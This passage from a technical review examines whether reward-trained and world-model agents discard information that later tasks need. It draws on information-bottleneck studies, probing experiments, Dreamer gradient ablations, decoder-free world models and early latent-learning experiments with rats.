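Mutual information seems to avoid the weakness of probes, because it counts information in any form. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it to follow small classifiers through training. Each network took 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. The layers gained information about the label in a short early phase, then lost information about the input over a much longer one. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data. If they were right, ordinary training would compress codes without an explicit penalty on I(X;Z), and the weakest premise of the brittleness argument would have general support.

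Saxe, Bansal and colleagues objected in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018) that the measured loss of information came mostly from the method of measurement. A network without internal noise computes Z exactly from X, and its activations are real numbers. If X is continuous, I(X;Z) is generally infinite, because a real number can carry unlimited detail. With 4,096 possible inputs, I(X;Z) is finite, but it stays at 12 bits as long as no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. The true quantity does not decline gradually in either case.

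To get a number that could change, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Their units used tanh, which maps any number into that range. If a unit has a weight of 0.5, inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 0.46 and 0.76, which fall in different bins. If the weight is 5, both outputs are above 0.999 and share a bin, though they still differ. As training enlarges the weights, more activations land in the two end bins, and the binned information falls. Saxe and colleagues calculated that, for a single tanh unit with random inputs, the binned information first rises with the weight and then drops towards 1 bit.

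They then repeated the experiment with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their outputs have no upper limit to cluster near, and the binned information rose throughout training. The ReLU networks still performed well on new data. Tanh networks also showed the decline when every update used the whole dataset, so random batches weren't its main cause.

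One response to the critique claimed that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021). In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found compression in networks without saturating units when they used estimators that adapt to the activations. The amount of compression varied widely with the random starting weights, and penalizing large weights increased it. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) agrees with Saxe and colleagues and attributes the compression in tanh networks to injected randomness.

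Much of this dispute concerns the total information about the input, which is a poor guide to brittleness. An agent needs particular variables later, and the total can rise while information about one of them disappears. Saxe and colleagues found this pattern when they divided the input into task-relevant and task-irrelevant parts. Information about the irrelevant part fell as the network learned the task, with no separate compression phase, while the total rose. Here too, the information is finite only if noise is assumed, so the result probably means that the irrelevant part became faint relative to that noise. It doesn't show that the irrelevant part vanished.

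Cui and colleagues reported that mutual information declined in image classifiers, but their measurement has the same difficulty. They estimated mutual information with a second neural network, although their classifier was deterministic and had continuous activations. Their frozen-transfer results don't depend on that estimate.

### Colour in the checkerboard task

Kleinman and colleagues avoided the problem of infinite information by probing for one named variable at a time. In their checkerboard task, taken from neuroscience, a board shows a mixture of red and green squares, with a red target on one side and a green target on the other. The targets swap sides at random between trials. The task is to reach for the target that matches the board's majority colour. The network receives the proportions of red and green and the colours of the two targets, but outputs only a direction. It needs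 the majority colour to work out the direction, but layers after that computation no longer need the colour.

The smallest network had five layers of ReLU units, narrowing from ten units to three, and was trained without explicit regularisation. After training, its last layer held 1 bit of usable information about direction and approximately none about colour. Usable colour information decreased with depth, so earlier layers still held much of what the last layer lacked. Because the last layer has only three units, Kleinman and colleagues could also plot its activations. The points for red boards overlapped those for green boards, which independently supported the probe result. Larger networks trained on versions with 10 and 20 colours also had little or no usable colour information in their last layers.

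The result changed when Kleinman and colleagues used different starting weights. They first trained some networks to report the colour for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then switched them to reporting the direction. Colour information fell after the switch but stayed well above zero. Training on the new task apparently settled on a solution close to the starting weights, so some colour information from the old task remained. Keeping it was a disadvantage, because networks with longer colour pretraining were less accurate on new boards.

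They also tested ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten numbered classes. The network only had to report whether the class number was odd or even, which takes 1 bit. Usable information about the exact class rose early in training, then fell around epoch 100 until the last layer held no more than the odd-or-even bit. That layer has 512 units, so lack of space can't explain the loss.

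The fall depended on the training settings. It occurred only with batches of 128 images or fewer. It also occurred when the initial learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was between 0.05 and 0.1, but not when it was 0.01. Accuracy was 95.8% at the low rate, and 96.5% and 96.8% at two of the higher ones. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the training task can therefore differ greatly in how much other information they keep.

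Early training on extra detail doesn't always reduce accuracy. Using CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, Kleinman and colleagues trained a network on the classes for 20 epochs before training it on the groups. Its accuracy on the groups was 85.6%, compared with 83.5% for a network trained on the groups throughout.

### Networks that keep their inputs

Kalburge and Lengyel found much less compression in networks trained on simple estimation problems. In one problem, two groups of 50 simulated neurons fire in response to the same hidden quantity, and the network has to estimate it. To combine this evidence with later evidence, a network needs only the posterior, which is the probability of each possible value given the input. They compared the trained networks with an ideal code for the posterior and with a "copycat" network whose hidden layer repeats its input. Probes could reconstruct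 the inputs about as well from the trained networks as from the copycat.

They also trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, to track a moving quantity over 40 steps. Networks with only 13 memory units lost part of the older input, though less than the ideal method would discard. Even networks with 5 units, too few to store the inputs needed, didn't learn the minimal sufficient code, the compact summary that would have served them best. Limited memory evidently doesn't guarantee that training will find this code.

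The two studies probed different layers. Kalburge and Lengyel's networks for static problems had a single hidden layer of 200 units, twice the number of inputs, so that layer could keep all the input information and the selection could happen at the output. In the checkerboard networks, colour disappeared from the last of several layers, after earlier layers had computed the direction. Depth may therefore explain much of the difference, though the studies also used different tasks and optimisers. Brittleness under frozen transfer could depend a good deal on which layer feeds the new head.

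### Better accuracy with less useful features

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested that idea on a larger scale, in image classification, in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained an image network, ResNet-50, eight times with each of nine losses on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its penultimate layer, just before the output, for each of eight other datasets. Separately, they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset.

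The table shows the results for five of the losses, in per cent. Softmax is the usual loss. Label smoothing softens the target labels slightly, the logit penalty discourages large outputs, and cosine softmax scores each class by the angle between the representation and that class's weights.

| Training loss | ImageNet | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned | Eight datasets, fine-tuned (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
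| softmax | 77.0 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 86.2 |
| label smoothing | 77.6 | 54.8 | 91.2 | 86.3 |
| logit penalty | 77.7 | 48.3 | 91.2 | 86.2 |
| cosine softmax | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| squared error | 77.2 | 15.3 | 91.4 | 85.6 |

Compared with softmax, cosine softmax improved ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but lowered accuracy with frozen features by 23.6 points on Cars, the dataset with the largest drops in accuracy. On photographs of pets, cosine softmax scored 91.1%, softmax scored 92.0%, and label smoothing scored slightly higher than softmax.

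Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer and found that the choice of loss had a consistent effect only in the last third of the layers. In the penultimate layer, the losses that improved accuracy pulled images of the same class closer together. This helps with the original labels but weakens the differences within each class. If a label covers several models of car, for example, the classifier can label them correctly without distinguishing between them, but a later task may require telling them apart.

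Both tests on the frozen networks, the linear classifier and one based on nearest neighbours, measure how easily a simple method can use the representation. Faint differences within a class might have survived in a form that neither could use. Fine-tuning removed the whole deficit on Cars, which is good evidence that these networks could recover the missing distinctions given labelled examples from the new task. The experiment supports the premise that training removes information from the last layers, but weakens the premise that recovering it is difficult, at least when labels are plentiful.

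### What value learning and policy learning group together

The networks described so far learned from given answers. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two kinds of agents trained on rewards. DQN learns the value of each action and chooses the highest, while PPO adjusts the policy directly and learns values only to help with that adjustment. Both used the same encoder design and learned to reach the goal of a labyrinth after six two-way choices.

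The researchers considered two ways to group the labyrinth's states. One groups states that have the same best action. The other groups states that have the same role in the task once the actions are renamed, a relation known as an MDP homomorphism. In a grid of four squares with the goal at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right squares are equivalent under this relation, because moving right from the top-left square reaches the goal, as does moving up from the bottom-right square. The state abstractions of Li and colleagues don't allow this renaming.

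Halvagal and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the representations of each pair of states, which is highest when the two activation patterns point in the same direction. After training with DQN, pairs with the same role were much more similar than pairs with the same best action, while PPO produced the reverse.

The two groupings could have been hard to tell apart, so the researchers counted the overlap. Of all pairs, 2.4% have the same role and 30% have the same best action. Of the pairs with the same role, 62% also share a best action, which explains some of the similarity that DQN showed for same-action pairs. But only 5% of the same-action pairs have the same role, so overlap can't explain PPO's pattern.

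DQN also reuses stored experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To control for this, Halvagal and colleagues trained SARSA, which learns values like DQN but uses fresh experience like PPO, in a smaller labyrinth. SARSA grouped states as DQN did, which suggests that the difference in grouping comes from learning values and not from the source of the data.

DQN may have learned something simpler than the structure of the task. Halvagal and colleagues note that grouping this labyrinth's states by value gives the same result as grouping them by role, so a network that tracked only value would show the same pattern. High similarity between two states' representations also doesn't mean that the network has merged them, since a probe might still separate them. Their tests on the games CartPole and Pong used mirror-image states instead, and the effect was weaker, particularly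 in Pong.

The researchers tested whether the groupings affect transfer by training agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replacing the heads, and training them on another. They used three random seeds and three games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong), which make six ordered pairs. Compared with training from scratch, DQN's average score rose in five pairs, though one gain was only 0.01, and PPO's rose in one. In DQN's clearest failure, pretraining on Space Invaders lowered its Pong score from 11.78 to 5.89. QR-DQN also learns values but gained in only three pairs and lost in two, and the published figures for the sixth are inconsistent.

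With three seeds, many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Halvagal and colleagues call the link correlational, since the methods differ in more than their groupings. They suggest testing for causation by adding a loss to PPO that makes it group states by role, but they haven't run this test.

### Counting what the targets require

In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) varies the number of things the training targets require while holding the rest of the system fixed, which none of the experiments above does. She uses artificial environments where she knows which variables the model ought to learn. The paper is a single-author preprint, and she makes no claim about natural images.

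The main experiments use a world model in the style of DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. The model's state has two parts, a recurrent memory h and a second code z. Four slowly changing variables determine a 64 × 64 image, which also contains a distractor that varies much more. A linear model can recover the four variables from the image with an R² of about 0.85 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean), so if z lacks them, the cause must be the training.

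The model trains on reconstruction throughout, but the distractor dominates that loss, as the theory predicts for high-variance backgrounds. Adding a head that predicts a task target can compensate only if the head has to rely on z. When Vakalis let the head read h as well, it used the information in h, and z did not encode the variables.

She then trained the value head on a single number, a weighted sum of the four variables. Probes recovered that sum from z with an R² of 0.487, but recovered the full set of variables with an R² of only 0.10. That is close to the average of about 0.12 expected from an R² of 0.487 on the sum if the four variables are independent and vary equally. When the target contained all four variables, R² rose to 0.765.

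The form of the head also changed between those two conditions, so Vakalis ran a cleaner test in which only the number of independent targets changed. She calls this number the supervision rank. If L is the list of true variables and each target in Y is a weighted sum of them, with the weights in a matrix U, then Y = UᵀL and

supervision rank = rank(Cov(Y)) = rank(UᵀΣU),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of L. The targets L₁ + L₂ and L₁ − L₂ have rank 2 if L₁ and L₂ vary independently. The targets L₁ + L₂ and 3L₁ + 3L₂ have rank 1, because the second adds nothing to the first.

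The number of variables that probes found in z matched the number of independent targets, from one to four. This held with a separate prediction head and, averaged over three seeds, with the value head. In the value-head runs, R² for the full set of variables was 0.110 with one target, 0.272 with two, 0.469 with three and 0.545 with four. Giving a single target more weight still added only one variable to z, so the larger total loss that comes with more targets doesn't explain the gains. Shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect.

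This is the closest experimental match to the claim that a single reward leaves needed variables out of a representation. It also suggests a remedy, since training to predict several different values added variables to the representation, while training harder to predict one value did not. But the value targets here are linear by construction. Vakalis points out that a nonlinear reward may depend on several variables in different ways and may therefore require the representation to include more of them, so an ordinary reward needn't have a supervision rank of 1.

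### When other training signals supply the variable, and when they don't

Extra reward targets help only with variables that the rest of the training leaves out. In another of Vakalis's environments, all four variables were plainly visible in every observation. A model trained on reconstruction alone learned all four, and so did models that also predicted one value or several. In every paired run, the model that predicted one value earned at least 90% of the return of the model that predicted several.

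Recurrent memory can also preserve information that the training objective doesn't require. In an environment where a cue appeared early and then vanished, the recurrent state retained information about the cue, but less of it as the delay grew.

A model trained with next-token prediction, which means predicting the next item in a sequence, failed to capture a variable present in its data. The variable was a coefficient, fixed for each episode, that set how strongly each value in a series depended on the previous one. It cannot be read from a single frame, but products of successive frames predicted it with an R² of 0.81. Probes of the trained model's states predicted it no better than chance, while control probes for information known to be in those states worked well.

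Vakalis calculated that knowing the coefficient would have lowered the model's prediction loss by only 0.32% to 0.35%. When she added a head that had to predict the coefficient, R² reached 0.78 in one run with the same architecture, data and number of steps. In another run the model memorised the training episodes, and only learned a rule that worked on new episodes after she raised the weight of the extra loss tenfold. She describes this analysis as exploratory, but it shows that a variable can be relevant to prediction and still have too little effect on the prediction loss for the model to learn it.

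A failed probe doesn't prove that a network lacks the information. In one comparison, a recurrent model could infer a hidden parameter either from each frame or from how the environment responded to actions over time. Linear probes couldn't read the parameter from the information that came from those responses (R² of about −0.03). That information still improved the model's predictions by about 0.015 nats per token, so the model was using something the probes had missed.

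Vakalis also could not predict which source a model would use by measuring how much the loss rose when she removed each one. In a related experiment, the model relied on the frames even when removing the slower route would have raised the loss more. In 20 runs that differed only in their random seeds, 9 models learned enough through the slower route to pass her probe's threshold and 11 did not, so a measurement from a single trained network may not be typical.

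### Lost information and lost ability to learn

An agent may also fail on a new task because its network has become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, or capacity loss when they mean a reduced ability to fit new targets. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is negative for every observation always outputs zero and receives no error signal, so further training can't revive it directly. By contrast, a unit that responds to A but ignores B still receives error signals and can learn to use B when the reward changes.

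A related problem is rank collapse, in which a layer's activations come to vary in fewer independent directions. Rank differs from Vakalis's count of known variables, because a layer can vary in hundreds of directions without encoding the variable that a new task needs. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2021 that rank can collapse when an agent learns values by bootstrapping, where the training targets include the agent's own value predictions. As Vakalis notes, Gulcehre and colleagues followed up in 2022 and found that the association between rank and return didn't persist when they varied the training settings. Low rank is therefore an unreliable sign of poor performance.

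Comparing an old encoder with a newly initialised network is a more direct test. If the old encoder has only lost information, retraining should let it recover what it lost, much as a new network would learn it. If it ends up worse than a new network given the same training, missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Halvagal and colleagues found that when they trained agents on the first Atari game for the full 200 million steps, instead of 10 million, transfer to the second game was neutral or negative compared with training from scratch. They suspect that many of the networks had lost plasticity, but they didn't test for it. Habits from the first game could also have led the agents into unhelpful parts of the second, and some negative transfer had already appeared after 10 million steps. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to probe the encoder trained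 on the first game for the variables that the second game requires, then train it and a new encoder on identical recorded experience.

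## Removing and adding prediction losses on the training task

Probes can show what information a network holds, but not whether the loss that put it there helps the agent. Researchers usually test that with an ablation, in which they train two versions of an agent that differ in one loss and compare their scores. In the ablations below, each version plays the task it trained on, so the scores measure how quickly an agent learns and its final performance, not how well it generalises to a new layout or reward.

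In the three-bit world with a reward for matching A, an agent can already earn 1 at every step with a code that keeps only A, so adding a reconstruction loss can't raise the best possible score. It can only help the encoder learn to keep A, or learn to do so sooner. A gain on the training task is therefore evidence that reward alone trains an encoder slowly or badly, but it isn't evidence that the agent will later need B.

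### How Dreamer works

The best-known ablations use Dreamer, a series of agents that learn a world model and train their policy inside it. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer, for simulated robots. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) extended it to Atari games with DreamerV2. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) presented DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) has since introduced Dreamer 4, but the gradient ablations below use DreamerV2 and DreamerV3.

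The recipe has six steps:

1. The agent acts and stores the images x, actions a and rewards r that result.
2. A recurrent network updates a memory, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), from the previous memory, code and action.
3. The encoder combines h_t with the new image x_t and produces a code z_t. In DreamerV2 this code has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Together, h_t and z_t make up the representation.
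4. A dynamics predictor guesses z_t from h_t alone, without the image.
5. Three heads take the representation as input. One rebuilds the image, one predicts the reward, and one predicts whether the episode will continue.
6. Starting from the representations of stored images, the model runs forward without any further images, for 15 steps in DreamerV2. The policy chooses the actions, the dynamics predictor supplies the next codes, and the reward head supplies the rewards. Another network, the critic, estimates the return beyond the last step. The policy learns to get a high return in these imagined sequences.

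Imagining experience takes little computation because the model doesn't have to generate images. Over a full Atari run, DreamerV2's policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, nearly 10,000 times the 50 million images from the game.

At each time step, the world model in DreamerV2 minimises

−ln p(x_t|h_t,z_t) − ln p(r_t|h_t,z_t) − ln p(γ_t|h_t,z_t) + β KL[q(z_t|h_t,x_t) ‖ p(z_t|h_t)].

The first three terms are the losses of the image, reward and continuation heads (γ_t is a discount that drops to zero when an episode ends). In the last term, q is the encoder's distribution over codes after it receives the image, and p is the distribution the dynamics predictor predicts beforehand. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them measures how much unexpected information the image added to the code. Its weight β is 0.1 on Atari and 1 on robot control.

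Dreamer's KL loss resembles the compression penalty of the information bottleneck, except that it does not penalize information the memory already predicts. In the three-bit world, storing B adds 1 bit to the loss in the first frame of an episode and nothing afterwards, while storing N adds 1 bit in every frame. Dreamer therefore has an explicit pressure to discard information, which ordinary reward training lacks. DreamerV3 softens this pressure by ignoring the KL loss whenever it is below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits.

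DreamerV2 doesn't train its world model on error signals from the policy or the critic. Reward can directly shape the representation only through the reward head, so this influence is easy to remove.

### Blocking the image signal or the reward signal

Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games. One version stopped the gradient from image reconstruction before it reached the representation, and the other did the same for reward prediction. In each version, both prediction heads still learned, but the head whose gradient was stopped could no longer change the representation.

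In the table, the median score is scaled so that random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 1. The capped score is the mean fraction of the human world record, with each game capped at 1. Hafner and colleagues consider the capped score the most reliable summary. A difference of less than 5% counts as a tie.

| Version of DreamerV2 | Median score | Capped score | Games better | Games worse | Ties |
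|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 1.64 | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| reward gradient blocked | 1.68 | 0.24 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| image gradient blocked | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

The agent did barely better than random play without the image gradient, but about as well as before without the reward gradient. One average, the mean score relative to a human professional, did fall from 11.33 to 6.18 when the reward gradient was blocked, but Hafner and colleagues warn that a few games on which the professional did poorly dominate this mean. The 11.33 may also be a copying error, because they report the same number for the final version of DreamerV2, while this experiment used an earlier version whose other scores were all lower.

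In the version without the reward gradient, the encoder received no direct information about which parts of the screen mattered for reward, yet its code contained nearly all the information the reward head and the policy needed. Reward still influenced the encoder indirectly, because the policy determined which parts of each game appeared in the encoder's training data.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that representations not tied to past rewards may generalise better to unseen situations, because blocking the reward gradient improved some scores. The experiment offers little support for this, since each agent played the game it had trained on, under the same reward. Blocking the gradient also lowered scores in more games than it raised them.

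The collapse of the version without reconstruction shows that this recipe depends on reconstruction, not that reward can never train a good encoder. Agents trained on reward alone can play Atari well. At the same number of frames, the model-free agents Rainbow and IQN reached median scores of 1.47 and 1.29 with no reconstruction loss. Dreamer's reward head gives the encoder less information than their value learning does because it predicts only the immediate reward. In a game where most frames give no reward, a code that never changes predicts most rewards correctly, and the KL penalty then discourages the encoder from storing anything else.

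Reconstruction can also miss small objects that matter to the score. In Video Pinball, the ball matters most, and DreamerV2 did poorly. Hafner and colleagues suspect that it did poorly because the ball occupies a single pixel. A rough calculation shows how little encoding the ball's position helps to reduce the loss. DreamerV2 works with images of 64 × 64 pixels, so an unpredictable ball could be in any of 4,096 places, and specifying which takes ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.83 to the loss. If the ball differs from the background by 1 unit of brightness, drawing it correctly reduces the squared-error loss by only about 0.5. A real ball moves smoothly, so the memory predicts most of its position and encoding the rest adds less to the loss, but any net reduction is still small.

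The *Nature* paper repeats the ablation with DreamerV3 on 14 tasks from several domains, this time blocking gradients from value prediction as well as reward prediction in the task-specific condition. Averaged over the tasks, blocking the reconstruction gradient reduced performance much more than blocking the reward and value gradients. Hafner and colleagues conclude that Dreamer relies mostly on its unsupervised objective, and they suggest that later versions could therefore pretrain on data without rewards. The wider range of tasks makes it less likely that the DreamerV2 result was specific to Atari, although the agent's design is largely the same in both tests.

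### Auxiliary losses in model-free agents

Supplementing reward with other predictions is an older idea than Dreamer. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner and colleagues accept that predicting rewards should be enough to learn a good representation when data are plentiful and varied. When data are limited, and especially when rewards are rare, they expect an agent to learn more from its observations. They cite UNREAL, an agent Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2016, as support.

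UNREAL is a model-free agent with added losses. One set of heads learns which actions would change the pixels in each part of the screen the most, so the encoder must support many reward-like targets at once. Another head predicts from a few recent frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero, and its training examples include rewarded moments more often than they occur in play. On a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, UNREAL learned about ten times as fast as the previous best agent and reached 87% of expert human performance on average. The mazes give few rewards, and the argument for extra predictions is strongest when rewards are rare.

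Later agents used losses that had worked for photographs. CURL, from Laskin, Srinivas and Abbeel in 2020, adds a contrastive loss. It takes two random crops of the same frames and trains the encoder to match each crop with its partner among crops of other frames. SPR, from Schwarzer and colleagues, instead adds a self-predictive loss, which trains the agent to predict its own representations several steps ahead, with targets from a slowly updated target network. On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, SPR reached a median of 0.415 on the human-player scale. The best earlier figure that Hafner and colleagues cite for that amount of play is 0.28.

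CURL's gain looks large in the scores that *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) collects for 20 simulated robot tasks with image inputs. The maximum score on each task is 1,000, and each agent had a million steps.

| Agent | Mean score | Image augmentation | Auxiliary or world-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 225.3 | no | none |
| CURL | 504.7 | yes | contrastive |
| DrQ-v2 | 677.4 | yes | none |
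| DreamerV3 | 739.6 | no | reconstruction and prediction |

CURL adds a contrastive loss to SAC and scores more than twice as high. But it also adds image augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as crops or small shifts. DrQ-v2 uses augmentation without an auxiliary loss and scores higher than CURL. Augmentation can help without any extra prediction because it trains the value head to keep its value estimate the same when the image shifts by a few pixels. DrQ-v2 also uses a different underlying learning algorithm from CURL, so we can't tell from the table how much of CURL's gain came from the crops.

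Xiang Li and colleagues separated the effects of self-supervised losses and data augmentation in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (2022). They replaced the contrastive loss in CURL's framework with many other self-supervised losses and compared the resulting agents with agents that had the same data and augmentation but no auxiliary loss. The added losses brought no meaningful improvement overall, so much of what earlier papers had credited to prediction was probably due to augmentation.

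That result weakens the case for auxiliary losses in model-free agents, but it doesn't apply to the Dreamer ablations, because the complete and altered versions of DreamerV2 processed images in the same way and differed only in which gradient reached the representation. The result also doesn't rule out gains from auxiliary losses where rewards are rarer than in the usual benchmarks.

The effect of a loss may also depend on what else trains the encoder. Voelcker and colleagues studied this in *When does Self-Prediction help?* (2024), using a mathematical analysis of linear networks and experiments on nonlinear ones. They concluded that self-prediction helps more when added to value learning, while reconstruction gives more useful features when it is the only loss. This fits the agents above fairly well. SPR adds self-prediction to an encoder that value learning already shapes, whereas DreamerV2's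 encoder gets no training signal from value learning and depends on reconstruction. An ablation in one kind of agent is therefore a poor guide to the other.

### World models without a decoder

If Dreamer needs reconstruction, that may be only because the rest of its training method provides too little information about the image. Several newer agents keep the recurrent memory and the imagined sequences but replace the image decoder. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) reports that an early alternative, the contrastive loss tested in the original Dreamer paper, did worse than reconstruction on most tasks.

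MuDreamer replaces reconstruction with two predictions. It predicts the value of each state, as in MuZero, and uses the previous representation and features of the new image to predict which action the agent took. It uses no augmented images. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its variation across a batch of examples, keeps the representations from collapsing to a constant. On the 20 robot tasks, its average score was 784.7, compared with 739.6 for DreamerV3.

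MuDreamer's advantage is narrower than its average suggests. It scored higher than DreamerV3 on ten tasks, lower on nine and tied on one. Without two tasks that use a four-legged robot, its average lead shrinks from 45 points to about 7. The DreamerV3 figures also come from an earlier publication, while Burchi and Timofte retuned the KL weights for MuDreamer. With DreamerV3's older KL weights, MuDreamer averaged only 601.1. With three seeds per task, the two agents seem to do about equally well.

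Results on Atari with two hours of play support the same conclusion. MuDreamer's mean score was 126% of human performance, compared with 112% for DreamerV3, but its median was lower, at 43% compared with 49%. Without its gains in three games (Boxing, Krull and Up N Down), MuDreamer's mean would also have been lower.

MuDreamer's ablations are more informative than its comparison with Dreamer because they change one loss at a time. Every version below also predicts rewards and whether the episode continues.

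| Extra predictions | Mean over 20 tasks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| values and actions | 784.7 | 849.6 |
| values only | 648.0 | 810.8 |
| actions only | 628.8 | 745.6 |
| neither | 505.4 | 493.2 |

The version with neither is not directly trained to represent anything beyond rewards and episode endings, which makes it similar to DreamerV2 with its image gradient blocked. It still gets about two-thirds of MuDreamer's score, whereas the DreamerV2 version got almost nothing on Atari. The agents differ in other ways, but one likely reason is that many of the robot tasks give a graded reward at every step, so predicting the reward requires information about the robot's position. Adding value prediction, whose targets also come entirely from reward, closes roughly half of the remaining gap. This is direct evidence that making more use of the same reward can replace some of what reconstruction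 provides.

Action prediction doesn't require rewards, and it helped most where they were rare, as in swinging up a pole with a reward only for success. On its own, it can discard information about things the agent can't influence, as Rakelly and colleagues showed with falling fruit. In MuDreamer, the reward and value heads can preserve that information if it affects the return.

Burchi and Timofte also trained a decoder as a probe of MuDreamer's representation, stopping its gradient so that it couldn't affect the representation. The decoder drew the scenes accurately, including details that no active loss required. They conclude that the representation contains all necessary information about the environment, which is too strong because their scenes contain little besides a robot, whose pose matters for reward anyway. When they increased the penalty on unpredictable codes, however, the decoder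 sometimes drew the floor or the robot's shadow as a plain patch. This is consistent with an explicit compression penalty removing detail that prediction doesn't need.

### Newer replacements and the augmentation confound

R2-Dreamer, from Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, keeps DreamerV3's other world-model losses and replaces reconstruction with a loss on correlations. An image network computes a list of features, and a linear layer predicts those features from the representation. If C_ij is the correlation, across a batch, between predicted feature i and actual feature j, the loss is

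Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ_{i≠j} C_ij².

The first sum rewards the representation for predicting each feature. The second discourages different features from carrying the same information. A constant code does badly because it correlates with nothing, so every C_ii is 0 instead of 1.

A code can avoid being constant or copying features and still lose information. In the three-bit world, suppose the three features are A, B and whether A and B differ. No two of them are correlated, and a representation that stores all three makes the loss zero, but it holds only 2 bits and has lost N. Features built the same way from A and N would also make the loss zero but lose B. As with other self-predictive losses, what the code keeps depends partly on how training proceeds.

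Morihira and colleagues found that R2-Dreamer was competitive on average with DreamerV3 on the 20 robot tasks and on 50 tasks with a robot arm, with five seeds per task. It did substantially better on five tasks where they had shrunk the important objects. In one, the target an arm had to reach was a third of its usual size, and in another, the ball to be caught was a twelfth. This supports the complaint about single-pixel balls, though they designed both the method and the test. Dropping the decoder made training 1.59 times as fast as their own version of DreamerV3 and 1.5 times as fast as Hafner's more efficient code.

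Augmenting R2-Dreamer's training images with random shifts improved performance only marginally on the ordinary tasks and clearly hurt it on the tasks with tiny objects, where a shift may remove or blur the detail that matters. Augmentation therefore can't explain R2-Dreamer's results without a decoder.

The same test had the opposite result for DreamerPro, an earlier decoder-free agent that trains its representation to agree across shifted copies of an image. Without the shifts, its performance fell close to that of Dreamer with the decoder simply removed. Augmentation is part of how DreamerPro's loss works, so comparing it with Dreamer can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the augmentation. TD-MPC2, another leading agent without a decoder, has a similar problem. When Hafner and colleagues ran its official code for the *Nature* paper, they found that it augments images and stacks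 several frames together, and that this was crucial to its performance. TD-MPC2's own paper doesn't mention either step.

Contrastive World Models takes a different route. Given the present representation and the actions that follow, the network must pick out patches of the true future image from among patches of other images. The matching pair consists of a present state and its real future, so the loss needs no augmented copies. Its ideal form is

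max I([s_t, a_{t:t+h}]; o_{t+h}),

the information that the state s_t and the actions up to time t + h give about the image o at that time. This is close to the forward objective, for which Rakelly and colleagues proved sufficiency under their assumptions. In practice, training maximises only a lower bound on it. With K candidates to choose from, such a bound can't exceed log₂ K bits, so 64 candidates can account for at most 6. The original Dreamer paper gave this limit as a drawback of its own contrastive loss.

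On three ordinary robot tasks, the contrastive agent, the original Dreamer and an agent with a self-predictive loss reached comparable final scores. Li reports larger differences with moving backgrounds, but whether reconstruction helps without them is a separate question. The experiment was a small-scale test of the objective, using three seeds and an old version of Dreamer. It is not evidence that the contrastive loss would match DreamerV3 on harder tasks.

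It is still disputed whether decoder-free agents have caught up. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which announces a workshop paper on Dreamer-CDP, describes earlier ones as consistently worse on challenging benchmarks. Dreamer-CDP predicts representations instead of pixels, in the style of a JEPA, and its developers claim that it closes the gap. The claim of an earlier gap is compatible with MuDreamer's results if the gap appears mainly on tasks harder than the robot suite. DreamerV3 already scores close to the maximum on many tasks in that suite.

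## Tests on new layouts and new rewards

To test directly whether an agent is brittle, researchers have to change something after training. They can change the layout and keep the reward rule, or change the reward and keep the environment. Psychologists were already testing rats with changed rewards in the 1920s.

### Rats in a maze without food

In 1929, H. C. Blodgett put hungry rats into a maze of six T-shaped junctions with a food box at the end. One group found food in the box and learned the route at a normal rate. Another group found the box empty and entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Blodgett then put food in the box, and these rats' errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had always found food, according to *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a critical review of such experiments.

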